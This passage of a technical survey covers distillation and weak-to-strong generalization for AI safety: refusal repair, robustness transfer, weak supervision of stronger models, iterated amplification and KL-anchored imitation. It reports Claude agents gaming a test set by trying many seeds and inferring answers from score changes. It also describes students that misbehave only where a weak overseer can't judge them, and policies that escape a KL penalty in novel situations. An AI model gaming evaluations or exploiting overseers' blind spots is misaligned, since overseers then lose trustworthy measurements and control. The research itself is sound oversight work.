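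They used this to pick, from the eight answers, the one whose internal representation least resembled the starting model's. Across three benchmarks, this cut the rate of harmful answers by 28% to 35% on average. General performance also fell, by 7.6% on grade-school math and 11.4% on a knowledge test. The inconsistency remained after further reinforcement learning, and the selection method still helped.

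Copying a safe teacher's refusals can make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), this happened to students trained on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which failed on only 3.1% of the prompts. The paper offers several explanations, including that the student magnified its teacher's small flaws and that it lost some of its earlier safety training. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training on safety data from another model family sometimes made a student safer but consistently hurt its reasoning, by 22.6 points in one case.

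### The original model as the safety teacher

A developer who has damaged a model's refusals usually still has the undamaged version. Thinking Machines used an earlier version of a model to restore instruction following, and Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, did the same for refusals. They fine-tuned three chat models on database queries and 1,500 harmful examples, which taught the models a useful skill but also made them comply with over 60% of harmful requests. They then trained a copy of each damaged model with two teachers. The original model supplied the target probabilities on harmful prompts, and the damaged model supplied them on database queries.

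When the damage, the repair and the test all used the normal chat template, repair reduced harmful compliance from 62.1% to 2.4% for Llama 2 (1.7% in the original model), from 61.6% to 7.9% for Qwen2.5 (originally 9.3%) and from 63.3% to 5.3% for Gemma 2 (originally 2.4%). Accuracy on the database task changed by no more than two percentage points. However, the original models were less safe in a bare format without the template, and the students inherited that. In that format, the original Llama 2's harmful compliance rate was 18.6%, and its repaired student's was 20.1%.

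Despite the title, the algorithm in Guo and colleagues' paper scores stored examples and has no step in which the student writes its own answers. The results therefore show that the original model is a good teacher for harmful prompts, but not what training on the student's own states adds.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, come closer to testing that. Their teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting harmful web pages as safer text, refusals and lessons. The student was an ordinary pretrained model of the same size and family. All versions of the student also received the same conventional safety training. Shang and colleagues measured harmful compliance, then fine-tuned each model on harmless math problems and measured it again:

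| Model | Before math training | After math training |
|---|---|---|
| Student, conventional safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student, on-policy from a conventionally trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Student, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| SafeLM with conventional safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The off-policy and on-policy students distilled from SafeLM looked equally safe at first, but after one pass of training on math problems their rates differed threefold. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's corrections on the student's own unsafe text. That's plausible, but the on-policy method also used reverse KL and the off-policy method forward KL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the states each student was trained on.

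The advantage persisted but shrank in larger students from another model family. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student reached 11.9% after the math training, compared with 16.7% for conventional safety training alone. In the small student, the advantage disappeared once at least a fifth of the later training data were harmful, while SafeLM itself remained much safer.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes using a frozen copy of the student as the teacher when no safer model is available. The copy gets extra instructions that steer it toward refusing harmful requests. The student doesn't see these instructions, but trains to match the copy's probabilities on the student's own answers. Shang and colleagues point out that the safety gained this way can't exceed what instructions alone can produce in the original model.

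### A precedent from image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers asked much earlier whether a teacher's safety passes to its student, and they had a precise way to measure it. Someone who knows a classifier's weights can alter an image so slightly that a person hardly notices, and still make the classifier get it wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right despite such changes. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, took teachers trained to withstand these changes and distilled them into a small network using only clean, unaltered images:

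| Teacher and task | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 10 categories | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| WideResNet, 10 categories | 45.8% | 5.5% |
| WideResNet with a different robust training method, 10 categories | 56.6% | 21.7% |
| WideResNet, 100 categories | 28.4% | 1.3% |

Students of an ordinary, non-robust teacher scored 0%, so a student can acquire some robustness from a robust teacher through clean images alone. The amount depends heavily on the teacher, but the teacher's own robustness is a poor guide to it. The student that scored 5.5% classified 92.5% of clean images correctly, compared with its teacher's 84.4%, so it would have looked like an improvement on an ordinary test.

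Goldblum and colleagues' solution was to train the student on altered images. Their loss, in its simplest form, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D\big(T(x),\,S(x+\delta)\big)\big]$$

where T(x) is the teacher's output on the clean image, S(x + δ) is the student's output on the altered one, and D measures how far apart the two are. For each batch, the method looks for the small change δ that does most to fool the current student. As in DAgger, the student's present weaknesses decide what it trains on next. With the ResNet18 teacher, the student's robust accuracy rose from 38.2% to 50.2%, higher than the teacher's own.

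The student could outperform its teacher because the teacher never had to classify an altered image. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the teacher's answer for the clean version remains a good target.

*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) also found that standard distillation didn't preserve robustness in image models. Training the student to match how the teacher's output responds to small changes in the input, as well as the output itself, helped. Under certain assumptions, a student trained this way is provably at least as robust as its teacher. Choosing a teacher is still difficult. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even the most robust teachers can produce fragile students, and that the difference in size between teacher and student doesn't explain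 why.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) applies much the same method to chat models, after finding that models trained by imitation to refuse became far less likely to refuse once an answer had begun. The student receives a disguised harmful request and writes a response. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, receives the plain request, which it would refuse, and supplies probabilities for each token of the student's response. These can serve as training targets because the student should refuse the request even when it is disguised. Training uses the responses that a judge marks as harmful, along with harmless prompts that keep the student's other behavior from drifting.

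## When the student is more capable than the teacher

In most of the experiments so far, the teacher was at least as capable as the student. People who oversee AI systems may end up less capable than the systems they oversee. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, the person checking it may be unable to tell whether the code is safe, and some of their corrections will be wrong.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

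Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this problem with a small model in the person's place. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels, including the mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student ends up more accurate than its teacher.

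They measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that copies its teacher exactly has a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by a factor of up to about ten million. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to 0 with the smallest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. The third task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, as reward models do when developers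 train chatbots on human feedback. This task, the closest to real oversight, had the worst results, with a PGR of about 0.1 that almost never exceeded 0.2.

A student that matches all of its teacher's labels also copies the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but for smaller students the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. The research group EleutherAI tested several such methods on open models and found that only the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

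In chess, it helped to go through intermediate sizes, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. This made little difference on the language tasks and none on the preference task. (Iterated amplification also builds up ability in steps, but its teacher is a person working with copies of the current model.)

Burns and colleagues list two main ways in which their setup is easier than the real problem. First, a future model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting human errors, so it could easily learn to copy its supervisors' mistakes. The students in these experiments had no such practice at predicting the errors of small models. Second, the pretraining data probably included people doing similar tasks, which may have made the students' abilities easy to bring out, but no human text demonstrates superhuman abilities. They add that future models may also generalize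 in ways nobody can yet predict.

### Results from 2026

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion on a chat preference task. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine Claude agents, which reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

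The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set also served to select methods. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best, and some worked out individual test answers from changes in the score. The best method carried over to math and code, but another worked on math and failed on code, where the student's own untrained guesses were much worse. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained half a point, which is within the noise.

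Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, discard labels that are likely to be wrong. They train a small network to predict, from the teacher's activations at the end of its answer, whether that answer is correct. This requires a dataset with known answers, but it can be a different one from the dataset that the student will learn from. The student then trains only on the labels that the network trusts most. These are some of the test scores, in percent:

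| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | All labels equally likely to be used | Trusted labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition math, Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

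The first row also shows a weakness of PGR. The student was far better than its teacher before training, so its PGR would have been 0.78 even if it had learned nothing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student's score. By that measure, unfiltered labels produced 87% of the improvement that correct answers did, and trusted labels produced all of it.

In the third row, the student did better with trusted labels than with correct answers, mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the student still scored 43.6%. The filter favored easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain this student's gain, because it scored only 35.9% with unfiltered labels on random puzzles of matching difficulty.

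The filter worked on new benchmarks in the same format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. An overseer without reliable answers for tasks similar to the new one can't train such a filter.

### Why a student can correct its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can improve on labels that are wrong or missing. Its running example is a teacher that classifies movie reviews by a crude rule. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

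The student can improve on this teacher by correctly labeling reviews that the teacher labeled wrongly (label correction) or didn't label at all (coverage expansion).

The theory treats each true class separately, so take only the reviews that are really positive. Two reviews are neighbors if, for example, one is a paraphrase of the other. Let α be the teacher's error rate on the reviews it labels. Label correction then has four conditions:

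- The teacher is right more often than wrong, so α is below one half.
- The student is consistent, meaning that it nearly always gives neighbors the same label.
- The student agrees with the teacher's labels on most reviews.
- Correctly labeled reviews have enough neighbors among the wrongly labeled ones. If the student gets a fraction p of the correctly labeled reviews right, the neighbors of those reviews must make up at least a fraction cp of the wrongly labeled ones. Lang and colleagues call this expansion.

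Suppose there are 1,000 positive reviews, the teacher labels 200 of them negative, and c = 0.8. Then at least 160 of those 200 have neighbors among the other 800. If a student labels the 800 correctly and always gives neighbors the same label, it must label those 160 positive too. It then disagrees with its teacher on at least 160 reviews and is wrong on at most 40, so its error rate is at most 4%, compared with the teacher's 20%.

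In general, let e be the share of labeled reviews on which student and teacher disagree, and let b be the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects. Each correction adds a disagreement and removes an error, so the student's true error rate is e + α(1 − 2b). The third condition, stated exactly, ensures that the student is right on at least three quarters of the correctly labeled reviews, so b is at least 3c/4. For a perfectly consistent student, this gives

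$$\text{error}\le e+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

The argument for unlabeled reviews runs in the other direction. Suppose the student gets a fraction m of them wrong. If expansion holds here too, those reviews have neighbors among at least a fraction cm of the correctly labeled ones, and a consistent student gets these wrong as well. The unlabeled reviews that it gets right similarly have neighbors among at least c(1 − m) of the wrongly labeled ones, where being right also means disagreeing with the teacher. So

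$$e\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,cm+\alpha\,c(1-m),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m\le\frac{e-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.2, c = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the student is wrong on at most about 8% of the unlabeled reviews. The full theorem assumes expansion only for groups above some minimum size, so the student could still be wrong about every review in a small group.

Lang and colleagues tested this on real movie reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model's representation of each review. On negative reviews, c was about 0.85, and the student's error rate was 4% compared with the teacher's 11%. On positive reviews, c was only about 0.50, and the student did slightly worse than its teacher, at 35% compared with 33%. The bound for positive reviews was 37%, so the theory had not promised an improvement. On unlabeled reviews, the student's error rates were 16% and 29%, which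 is much better than guessing. (The student's figures are the worst of five runs.)

A student that only counts words can fail completely. It can fit every training label by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and all other words zero. It then repeats all the teacher's mistakes and can only guess on reviews that contain neither word. This student breaks the consistency condition, because a paraphrase that drops "horrible" changes its answer.

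One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found uses a similar idea. It favors examples whose neighbors in the student's own representation have the same weak label, and it reached a PGR of 0.75.

### States the weaker teacher doesn't understand

Most tests of weak-to-strong generalization use single questions from the distribution that the teacher was trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), the teacher instead learned to classify ordinary photographs and then labeled photographs with noise, blur or other alterations. The student was less accurate than its teacher for 11 of the 19 kinds of alteration.

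One approach trains the student on a weighted combination of several teachers' labels. The student starts with examples on which all the teachers agree, and training then adjusts the weights along with the student. The most accurate teacher usually ended up with the largest weight, even though training used no ground-truth labels.

They also tested a change in values. Teachers with 0.5 billion parameters learned which of two answers people found more helpful. To train a student with 7 billion parameters, the teachers then judged which of two answers was less harmful. On preference tasks including this one, the weighted combination of teachers beat the best alternative by 33%. But the combination works by finding the teachers that do best on the new data, so it can't do much about a mistake they all make.

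This problem is harder for agents because an agent's ability determines which states it reaches. For example, a student that breaks into a server where its teacher always failed reaches states that appear in none of the teacher's transcripts. In Lang and colleagues' terms, these states may have no labeled neighbors, in which case c is 0 and the theory gives no guarantee.

DAgger would collect the teacher's labels for those states, but this only helps if the labels are right. If a weak teacher misreads a certain kind of system log and recommends the wrong action 60% of the time, more labels will make the student more confident in the wrong action. Even the larger teacher that Zhao and Yu tested usually failed when it tried to finish a smaller student's task. A weaker teacher would probably do worse with a stronger student's half-finished work, which may rely on a plan the teacher can't follow.

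Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, did get good results on multi-step tasks. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters attempted each task several times. The researchers merged its attempts into a tree that branches wherever two attempts take different actions, then searched the tree for the path with the best results. The 13-billion-parameter student trained on those paths. The table gives average rewards out of 100:

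| Model | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model trained on expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Student trained on the best paths in the tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Strong model trained to prefer expert demonstrations to its own attempts | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

However, the environment scored every attempt, so the weak model never had to judge whether an action was good. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent misused its access has no such score. The tree also contains only states that the weak model reached. These results show that a strong model can learn from a weak one's exploration, but they don't test weak supervision of states that only the strong model can reach.

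There is less evidence about safety behavior. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) reports that fairness and robustness passed from weak to strong language models much better when both models were trained with an extra penalty for violating them, but privacy did not pass to the student at all. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes a more worrying possibility, that a student misbehaves only where its teacher can't judge it. In the paper's example, the strong model learns during training that its teacher doesn't recognize amphetamine, then misbehaves when asked about methamphetamine, another drug the teacher doesn't recognize.

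### Matching representations instead of answers

A weak teacher may still be useful on inputs that it can't label. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) uses a small image classifier that is robust to noise, blur and similar damage to make a larger one robust. The student learns which images the teacher represents as similar. It doesn't copy the teacher's labels, because the teacher may have learned entirely different categories, which would make those labels meaningless to the student.

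For each batch of the student's own training images, the method takes the activations of one layer in the teacher and one in the student. It then computes a score called CKA (centered kernel alignment), which is high when pairs of images that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. The student minimizes

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\,(1-\text{CKA})$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is its ordinary classification loss and α here sets the balance between the two goals. The student trains only on clean images, as in Goldblum and colleagues' first experiments.

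In the main tests, the teachers had trained on 15 kinds of image damage, and the students were tested on four others. Pogoncheff and Beyeler measured how much the method closed the gap between the original student and one trained directly on damaged images. When the teacher classified images into 10 categories and the student into 100, the method closed 32.6% of the gap, compared with 16.2% for the next best method. With a harder dataset for the student, the figures were 16.2% and 5.8%. For a student 25 times larger than its teacher, the method closed 22.4% of the gap. Most of the gap remained, but the method beat every alternative, including one that matched the teacher's activations directly.

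They then trained 144 teachers with different architectures, datasets and degrees of robustness, and used each to teach three students, for 432 pairs in all. Three measurements of the teacher explained 74% to 85% of the variation in the students' robustness:

- how well the teacher's features still predict the right category when an image is damaged
- how accurately a simple classifier can sort the student's images using the teacher's features
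- how often that classifier is right where one using the student's features is wrong

The first measurement alone explained more than half. A developer could therefore use it to choose a teacher before training the student. This is encouraging after the adversarial experiments in the previous section, where a teacher's robustness poorly predicted its student's. However, the two studies measured different kinds of robustness.

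Results on language were mixed. Adding the method to ordinary training on labels from a small GPT-2 model raised the largest student's PGR from 0.18 to 0.24 on science questions and from 0.66 to 0.68 on commonsense questions. On yes/no questions about a passage, no student beat its teacher with or without the method. The abstract of the 2026 conference version by Pogoncheff and Beyeler reports that the method also improved safety training in language models.

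The method still depends on the teacher having useful features for the student's inputs. Blur looks much the same in a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck, so a teacher that has never seen a truck can help. It's unclear whether a weak model represents anything useful about a plan it can't follow.

### The right concept or the teacher's mistakes

One explanation for weak-to-strong generalization is that the student already learned the right concept in pretraining, and the teacher's labels only need to identify it. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that this can happen in a simple model, where the student learns a task's easy features from its teacher and gets the hard ones from its own pretraining. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly attributes the gains to differences in knowledge between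 the two models. Because of these differences, a student that starts at 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy.

Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence for this explanation. They trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from a strong model's activations, and it was right 72% of the time. After the model had trained on weak labels, a new classifier of the same kind reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct answers. So the weak labels had made the right answer easier to find inside the model, despite their mistakes. Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them.

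But the students did learn some of those errors. Their agreement with the teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's own accuracy, which is only possible if they repeated some of its mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct answers. Tiapkin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in teacher hacking, where the student kept getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the real target.

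Both explanations are probably partly right, with the student learning the intended concept first and the teacher's mistakes later. If so, the outcome depends on how easy the mistakes are to learn. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, students generalized better when their teachers' errors were harder to imitate. Human errors could be among the easiest for a language model to imitate, because its training data contains so many of them.

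## Inferring a derived model's safety from its overseen teacher

A developer who has spent months checking a model would like the cheaper copy to inherit the result. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Overseers checked the teacher on some set of states and found that it behaved safely there.
2. The student matches the teacher on the states in its training data.
3. Therefore, the student is safe in the states it meets in use.

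This doesn't follow, because each line refers to a different set of states.

### What the inference leaves out

If the overseers checked a state that is missing from the training data, we know what the teacher does there but not what the student does. The student has also copied unchecked behavior from any state in the training data that the overseers skipped.

Suppose that 99% of a customer-service model's conversations resemble ones that the overseers checked, and 99% resemble ones in the training data. Then at least 98% resemble both, but if the model has a million conversations a day, up to 20,000 of them may not. To infer that the model is safe in those, the developer must also assume that good behavior carries over to unfamiliar states. The language-tag experiments, in which training on English alone made a model ignore a Spanish tag, are a good reason to test that assumption.

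The developer also needs to know how rare a tolerable failure is. Let p be the probability that one of the teacher's rollouts contains a disaster, and q the same probability for the student. If the KL divergence between their complete rollouts, with the student's distribution first, is at most K, then

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le K$$

If the teacher's disaster rate p is one in a million and K is 0.02 nats, which is a very close match for a 500-token answer, the student's disaster rate q can be as high as 0.29%, nearly 3,000 times the teacher's. If the 0.02 nats is instead the divergence with the teacher's distribution first, as in ordinary distillation, q can reach about 2%. These are worst cases, in which the student differs from the teacher almost entirely in how often it causes disasters, but a developer who knows only K can't rule them out.

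Finally, the checks have to be as informative about the student as they were about the teacher. A teacher may have left a password alone because it didn't know how to use it, but a more capable student might know how. A detector that reads the teacher's activations may not work on a student with different weights. And if the distillation data include the overseers' test prompts, the student might pass those tests by repeating memorized answers.

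### Iterated distillation and amplification

One well-known proposal, from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, uses this inference repeatedly. Christiano wanted to train systems much more capable than people without giving them a reward to maximize, since a slightly wrong reward could lead to very bad behavior. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing the scheme, explains it using the example of a personal assistant.

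A person H first trains a model A₀ to do an assistant's work as H would do it. H then takes on harder work with many copies of A₀, giving one copy the meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the budget. This combined system is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than H could alone. A new model A₁ learns to imitate the whole system directly, and copies of A₁ become H's helpers in the next round:

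$$A_{n+1}=\text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H,A_n)\big)$$

The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. Its network suggested moves, a search used the network to find better ones, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the idea in algorithmic environments and found that it could learn complex behavior efficiently without an external reward function. This is some evidence about capability, but such tasks involve no safety behavior that a model could lose. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method with the same general structure. A strong model answers a question, and a weak model comments on the answer. A frozen copy of the strong model that is given the comments then serves as the teacher for a copy that isn't.

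According to the guest post, the scheme requires that both steps robustly preserve alignment and that some people can keep extending their abilities by delegating. For distillation, this means each new model must behave as its overseer would have, without losing anything important that the overseer values. So the inference from teacher to student has to hold in every round, and each round's student helps to teach the next.

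Small failure rates can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose each copy gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and H combines ten answers so that any harmful one makes the result harmful. The combined system then fails 9.6% of the time. If the next model copies that rate, the following round fails 63% of the time.

Voting can reverse this growth. If three copies answer each question and any two good copies can always outvote a bad one, a harmful answer gets through only when at least two copies fail. That reduces the failure rate per answer from 1% to 0.03%, and combining ten such answers gives a failure rate of 0.3%, still below the original 1%.

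But this calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Copies of the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and voting raises the error rate on those inputs. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time on a question, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Voting also gets harder when a question has many good answers, because the good copies may not rate one another's answers as good.

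In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that he could not see a concrete setup in which all parts of the scheme work at once. The proposal leaves both steps partly unspecified, and fixing one problem may make another worse. For example, voting improves reliability but leaves each copy less time to think.

### Imitators that can't do what the teacher does

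Christiano identified a separate problem with imitation in *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds, but the pile collapses in 5% of attempts. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over in almost exactly the way the person does.

By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The person fails in 5% of attempts, so the KL divergence with the robot's distribution first is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. If the robot stacks the blocks slowly, which the person never does, the divergence is infinite.

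The developer would prefer slow success. The example undermines the idea that a copy is safe because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A student that can't match its teacher has to do something else, and the loss may favor a substitute the developer wouldn't want. The problem could get worse with each round of amplification, since a model of fixed size eventually can't reproduce what a person can do with many copies of its predecessor.

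As a fallback, Christiano suggests having the student maximize a score, such as a rater's judgment of how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. The robot would then stack the blocks slowly. But the student would again be maximizing a score that may be slightly wrong, which imitation was supposed to avoid.

### An imitator that asks for help

Another option is to have the student signal when it can't predict what the teacher would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps many candidate models of its demonstrator (the teacher) and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule each time the demonstrator acts.

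At each step, the imitator ranks the candidates by their current probability. It takes a candidate seriously if its probability is at least α times the total for that candidate and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses. For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any of these serious candidates gives it:

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\min_{m\,\in\,\text{serious}} m(a\mid h)$$

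Here h is the history so far. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator queries the demonstrator for an action.

Suppose that, for the customer-service model that finds a password, one serious candidate predicts that the demonstrator reports the leak with probability 0.99 and logs in with probability 0.01, while another predicts the reverse. The minimum is 0.01 for each action, so the imitator takes each with probability 0.01 and asks for help the other 98% of the time. If both candidates predicted 0.99 for reporting, it would ask for help only if they disagreed about how to divide the remaining 0.01.

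If the true demonstrator is among the candidates with initial probability w, it stays in the serious set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it is there, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability of its own than the demonstrator would. Requests for help also become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

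$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The imitator may never stop asking completely, but the sum stays finite only if the frequency of its requests falls toward zero. The paper also proves that an event very unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator. The bound on the event's probability under the imitator shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of its probability under the demonstrator, so making a disaster a thousand times rarer for the demonstrator lowers the bound by much less than a factor of a thousand.

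Unlike most earlier theory, these results don't require the environment to restart after a mistake. For example, a car that is always replaced after a crash can learn from crashing, but a sales representative can't restart a relationship with a client.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a travel agency whose clients quit if their restaurant recommendations don't match their tastes. With 531,441 candidate demonstrators and α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times over 32,768 steps, about three in eight of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem guarantees far less. If all the candidates start out equally likely, its bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum over those steps can't exceed 32,768.

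A developer can't list every plausible demonstrator, and the real one may not be on the list. A more practical version trains several networks and requests help when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite earlier experiments in which such an ensemble made an imitator more robust. But networks trained in the same way can agree on a wrong answer. In the two-weight example, a penalty on large weights leads every student to the same wrong rule, so an ensemble of them would agree almost perfectly at f = 0 and would not request help.

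### How many questions would it need?

In the comments on michaelcohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post presenting the paper, Christiano raised the question of how many questions the imitator would need to ask. If only one of N candidates is right, and each wrong one differs from the truth on a different decision, each question eliminates only one wrong candidate, so the imitator may need about N questions. If the candidates are equally likely at the start, N is one divided by the true candidate's initial probability, and N could be astronomically large for a detailed model of a person.

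Cohen replied that this case is unrealistic, because ordinary data would quickly eliminate most wrong candidates. If each observation rules out half of them, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of N. Christiano agreed that this could hold for a while, but said it would not hold for candidates that predict the demonstrator almost perfectly and differ only on rare, important decisions. If such a candidate takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the true one, it could start out 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, and the number of questions could grow in proportion.

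Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer questions when the demonstrator is deterministic and has two possible actions. Suppose the dangerous candidates have a total initial probability of at most ε, and the true one has at least δ. For each action, the imitator adds up the initial probabilities of the remaining candidates that predict it. If one action's total is higher by more than ε, or no remaining candidate predicts the other action, the imitator takes that action. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. The dangerous candidates alone can't account for a lead of more than ε, so the safe candidates' total must also be higher for that action. The rule needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, which is about a hundred when ε = 1% and δ = 0.01%.

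Christiano accepted this analysis for the case it covers but thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. In the same thread, Evan Hubinger pointed out that developers train neural networks by gradient descent, and that most of the danger probably comes from how this differs from Bayesian updating. Both concerns still seem serious, since nobody knows how to measure ε/δ for a real network.

### A penalty for leaving a trusted imitator

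Developers often use an imitator as an anchor. They train a model by reinforcement learning but subtract a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from a base model, which learned to predict human text. If $\pi_0$ is the base model, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y\mid x)/\beta}$$

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. The policy can't do anything that has zero probability under the base model. But if one answer's reward exceeds another's by 10β, training multiplies its relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An answer that was very unlikely can therefore become common.

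Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection weakens in novel situations. Suppose the people whose behavior we trust would never log in with a stranger's password. If the imitator's training data never shows them finding one, the data doesn't rule out logging in, and the imitator might give it a probability of 1%. A new model that also logs in 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly and incurs no penalty. The imitator's own error, measured as KL(trusted people ‖ imitator), is only about 0.01 nats. But KL(new model ‖ trusted people) is infinite, because the new model sometimes does what the trusted people never do.

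The main theorem extends this to whole policies. An ideal Bayesian imitator gives every computable hypothesis some initial probability, with shorter programs getting more. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, there is a modified version that follows a different policy after some event E that has never happened. Both programs fit the past equally well, so if the added instruction takes Δ bits, the modified program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's probability. A reinforcement learner can therefore switch to the other policy after E for a total penalty of about Δ bits.

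Policies that maximize a reward can have short descriptions, such as a search for whatever earns the most reward. The bound doesn't depend on how careful the trusted people were or how much data the imitator saw. More data can only help by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a policy on top of Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a tutor in a chat, and Mixtral wrote the pupil's replies. A small sentiment model scored how positive those replies sounded, and that score was the reward. They limited the total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats per conversation instead of using the usual per-token penalty.

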